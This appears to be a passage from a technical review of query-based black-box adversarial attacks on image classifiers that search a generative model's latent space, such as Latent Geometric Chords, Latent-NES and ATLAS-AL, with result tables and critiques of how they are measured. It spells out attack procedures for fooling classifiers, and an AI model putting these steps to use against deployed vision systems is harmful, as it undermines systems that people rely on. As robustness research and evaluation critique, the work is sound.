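1. Move the code in a random direction until the label changes, then use binary search to find a boundary point.
2. Make about 30 small random changes to the code there, and estimate the boundary's direction from the labels. Later rounds use more queries, in proportion to the square root of the round number.
3. Draw a semicircle whose diameter runs from z₀ to the boundary point, in the plane that contains this line and the estimated direction. Use bisection to find where the semicircle crosses the boundary again.
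4. Repeat from the new boundary point until the budget runs out.

Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to z₀ as the old boundary point. If the boundary is flat and the estimated direction is right, the semicircle crosses the boundary at the point nearest z₀. For example, if the old point is 10 away and the shortest route to the boundary leaves z₀ at 60 degrees to the diameter, the crossing is 10 · cos 60° = 5 away. Like Zhao and colleagues' search, however, this one reduces the distance between codes, which reduces pixel distance only indirectly.

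Khine and colleagues tested it on 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per classifier, against four searches that don't use a generator. The table gives the mean L2 distance from the photograph to the mislabelled image, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Classifier | Search | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Latent Geometric Chords | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
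| ResNet-50 | Best of the other four | 23.0 | 15.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| VGG16 | Latent Geometric Chords | 12.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| VGG16 | Best of the other four | 12.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Vision transformer | Latent Geometric Chords | 11.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Vision transformer | Best of the other four | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

On ResNet-50, the code search does far better than the other methods at every budget. On the other two classifiers, it is slightly ahead at 1,000 queries but behind at 5,000. On the vision transformer, its distance fell by 20% between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, while the best competing method's fell by 42%. This could be because a short code allows quick early progress but leaves out the closest errors, although the search could also stall simply because it minimises code distance.

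Khine and colleagues reply that L2 distance is a poor guide to appearance. On the vision transformer at 10,000 queries, their images have a mean LPIPS of 0.010, compared with 0.019 for the rival method that is closest in L2. They describe the damage done by such rivals as severe, but neither method changes the images much, with an SSIM of 0.993 for that rival and 0.996 for theirs.

A comparison on faces gives better evidence for adding the difference to the original. Latent Geometric Chords and Latent-HSJA, an older label-only search that returns a GAN's image directly, were both used to change a face's predicted gender. At 1,000 queries Latent-HSJA was ahead, with an LPIPS of 0.052 against 0.111. By 10,000 queries it had improved only to 0.037, while Latent Geometric Chords had reached 0.010. A fixed reconstruction error would limit Latent-HSJA's improvement in this way.

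The headline sixfold reduction in distance comes from searches for a particular wrong label on ResNet-50, where Khine and colleagues' method reached a distance of 12.8 and CGBA, whose semicircle it borrows, reached 77.9. The best rival reached 21.6, a 1.7-fold difference. These searches start from a photograph of the target class. If the photograph's code doesn't give the wanted label, up to 50 steps of Adam correct it by lowering a classification loss. Adam needs gradients, and Khine and colleagues don't say which classifier supplies them. If it is the classifier under attack, the search uses more than that classifier's answers, which this setting doesn't allow.

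### Latent-NES: queries during denoising

Chen, Cheng and colleagues brought score-based search to diffusion models in November 2026. Like DiffAttack, their method inverts a photograph through the last five of Stable Diffusion's 20 stages. It then updates the noisy code six times, once before denoising and again after each of the five stages. Each update can use up to 60 or 120 queries, so the search uses at most 360 or 720 per image.

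They adapted six existing score-based methods. One of these, Latent-NES, uses the estimate described above with 15 random directions. Each estimate takes 30 queries, so 60 queries allow two steps and 120 allow four. Latent-NES keeps only the signs of the estimate and moves every number in the code up or down by 0.05. No number may move more than 0.1 in one update. The score uses whichever wrong label the classifier currently ranks highest.

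An update stops when the decoded image fools the classifier, but denoising then continues and can undo the success. Fully denoising every candidate before submitting it to the classifier would avoid this. For Latent-ZOsignSGD, a close relative of Latent-NES, Chen and colleagues found that doing so once at the start, with the same 360 queries, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only to 34.5%, instead of 21.8%, and took about six times as long.

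The next table compares Latent-NES with transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. APA-GC, like DiffAttack and ACA, is a diffusion-based attack that follows a surrogate's gradient. Accuracy is averaged over eleven classifiers, and lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The pixel changes are root-mean-square values calculated from PSNR, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Queries to the target | Accuracy left | Pixel change | LPIPS |
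|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 89.4% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 0.075 | 0.143 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 0.126 | 0.386 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 0.088 | 0.220 |
| Latent-NES | up to 360 | 24.2% | 0.069 | 0.109 |
| Latent-NES | up to 720 | 12.6% | 0.069 | 0.108 |

Latent-NES stays closer to the photographs than competing methods by both measures. The difference is also visible in the published pictures, where ACA inserted an extra aircraft into one scene and APA-GC left scribble-like marks on a racetrack, while the latent searches mostly altered fine textures, such as that of a licence plate.

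These images are closer only in relative terms. A pixel change of 0.069 is an L2 distance of about 27 for an image of this size, while Latent Geometric Chords found errors at 7 to 12 with 1,000 label-only queries. Most of the pixel change probably comes from Stable Diffusion's copy of the photograph. Latent-SimBA, which changes one number of the code at a time, left accuracy at 79.6%, so it had altered little that mattered to the classifiers, yet its images still had about 74% of Latent-NES's mean squared pixel change.

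Chen and colleagues also tried guiding the denoising towards the classifier's second choice of label. With 60 queries per update and the stronger of two settings, this lowered accuracy from 24.2% to 13.6%, but raised LPIPS from 0.109 to 0.165. They acknowledge that this guidance can add features of the competing class to the image, and they report no test in which people checked the labels. The additional images counted as mislabelled are therefore the ones most likely to have changed so much that the classifier's answer is correct. Their alternative, which searches for a small change to the caption's internal representation, lowered accuracy to 16.3% with almost no effect on LPIPS and used about 61 extra queries per denoising stage.

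One of their comparisons exposes a weakness in searches that end exactly on the boundary. They ran Latent-HSJA on the same inverted codes and saved the results as 8-bit images, which rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. After rounding, the classifier gave many images their original label again. With more queries the images came closer to the photographs, but ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 37.9% at 360 queries to 45.2% at 7,200. Latent Geometric Chords also ends on the boundary, and Khine and colleagues don't mention rounding. Moving slightly past the boundary would solve the problem, though the images would be a little farther from the photographs.

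### ATLAS-AL: choosing where to ask next

*ATLAS-AL*, from October 2026, uses its queries to map where a generator's errors occur. It has no original photograph, so it reports no distance to one. Its rule for choosing queries is still relevant because it uses every earlier answer instead of only those from the current round.

The program fits a Gaussian process to the answers so far. This is a statistical model that gives each untested code a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. The score is positive when the classifier prefers the chosen wrong label. The program then places small cubes, called trust regions, and draws its next queries inside them. "Adaptive" means that it chooses new places for the cubes each round. It ranks possible centres in two ways:

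- To find the edge of the error set, it maximises cβσ − |μ|, which favours codes with a predicted score near zero or a high uncertainty.
- To collect errors, it maximises βσ + βσP(1 − P) + wP, where P is the probability that the score is positive.

A further term keeps the cubes apart. In the toy tests, β was 1.96 and the default weights were c = 2 and w = 40. Suppose two codes both have σ = 0.5, one with μ = 0.1 and the other with μ = 3. The first formula scores them 1.86 and −1.04, so the edge search goes to the uncertain code. The second formula scores them 24.4 and 41.0, so the collecting search goes to the code that is almost certainly an error.

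Since the predictions may be wrong, a second model learns the first one's mistakes from randomly chosen codes and corrects for them. In a toy problem with 100 dimensions, using 50 of 650 queries for this correction raised the share of the target region that the model recognised from 0.2% to 20.3%.

The image tests used 20 pairs of source and target classes, with 650 queries per pair. "Spacing" is the mean distance between nearest neighbours divided by the mean distance between all pairs of errors, so a low value means tight clusters. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient.

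| Classifier | Search | Pairs with an error | Queries to first error | Errors found | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ATLAS-AL | 95% | 164 | 174 | 0.63 |
| MNIST | NES | 75% | 181 | 226 | 0.58 |
| MNIST | SignHunter | 100% | 60 | 255 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | Random codes | 26% | 408 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | ATLAS-AL | 100% | 162 | 115 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | NES | 85% | 98 | 145 | 0.61 |
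| ImageNet, adversarially trained | SignHunter | 85% | 147 | 195 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | Random codes | 55% | 25 | 15 | 0.93 |

ATLAS-AL found fewer errors than the two gradient estimators, but its errors were less clustered than SignHunter's and spread over a wider area than those of NES. A varied set of errors can show what triggers a mistake. Every image in the set of stingrays mislabeled as great white sharks showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background. BayesOpt, an older method that also models the scores, is better for finding a single error quickly. It succeeded on every pair in both tests, after a mean of 36 queries on MNIST and 102 on ImageNet.

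### What a success rate means when budgets differ

The effect of a larger query budget depends on the search. Latent Geometric Chords starts from a mislabelled image, so its success rate without a distance limit is 100% by construction and is a poor measure of the search. Further queries only bring the image closer to the original. Latent-NES limits how far the latent code can move. Doubling its query budget halved the classifier's remaining accuracy but hardly changed the mean distance, so mean distance is a poor measure of what this search gains from more queries.

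Which method wins can also depend on the query budget. APA-GC, which sends no queries to the target, beats Latent-NES when Latent-NES has 360 queries and loses when it has 720. On ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, Latent-ZOsignSGD left a mean accuracy of 53.9% with 180 queries, 22.4% with 360 and 7.4% with 1,440. Stopping at 180 queries would have made the same classifiers look much more robust.

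Average query counts are misleading when they leave out failures, as they do in the *ATLAS-AL* table. On ImageNet, random codes found no error for 45% of the pairs. When they did find one, the first took an average of 25 queries, compared with 162 for ATLAS-AL. If each failure counts as 650 queries, the averages become about 306 for random codes and 162 for ATLAS-AL.

The same correction reverses a comparison of query counts in the September 2026 study of natural transformations by Song and colleagues. In their Adversarial Scenario Attack, a language model proposes changes of background, weather or surface colour, and an image editor makes them, with a limit of 100 queries. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 94.1% of images after a mean of 9.1 queries, while a rival called MCGAttack succeeded on 82.6% after a mean of 4.2. Counting each failure as 100 queries raises the means to about 14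 for the Adversarial Scenario Attack and 21 for MCGAttack.

Even the corrected figures come from different tasks. MCGAttack makes small changes to pixels, after more than 19 hours of training on other classifiers. The Adversarial Scenario Attack needs no such training, but it has no pixel limit and can replace everything behind the main object. Its images averaged 0.78 to 0.80 on a similarity score computed from a neural network's features, while MCGAttack's averaged 0.93 to 0.94. The Adversarial Scenario Attack's higher success rate therefore does not measure how near the closest error is.

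Khine and colleagues offer a fairer comparison by allowing each search 3,000 queries and counting a success only if the image also meets a set limit on SSIM or LPIPS.
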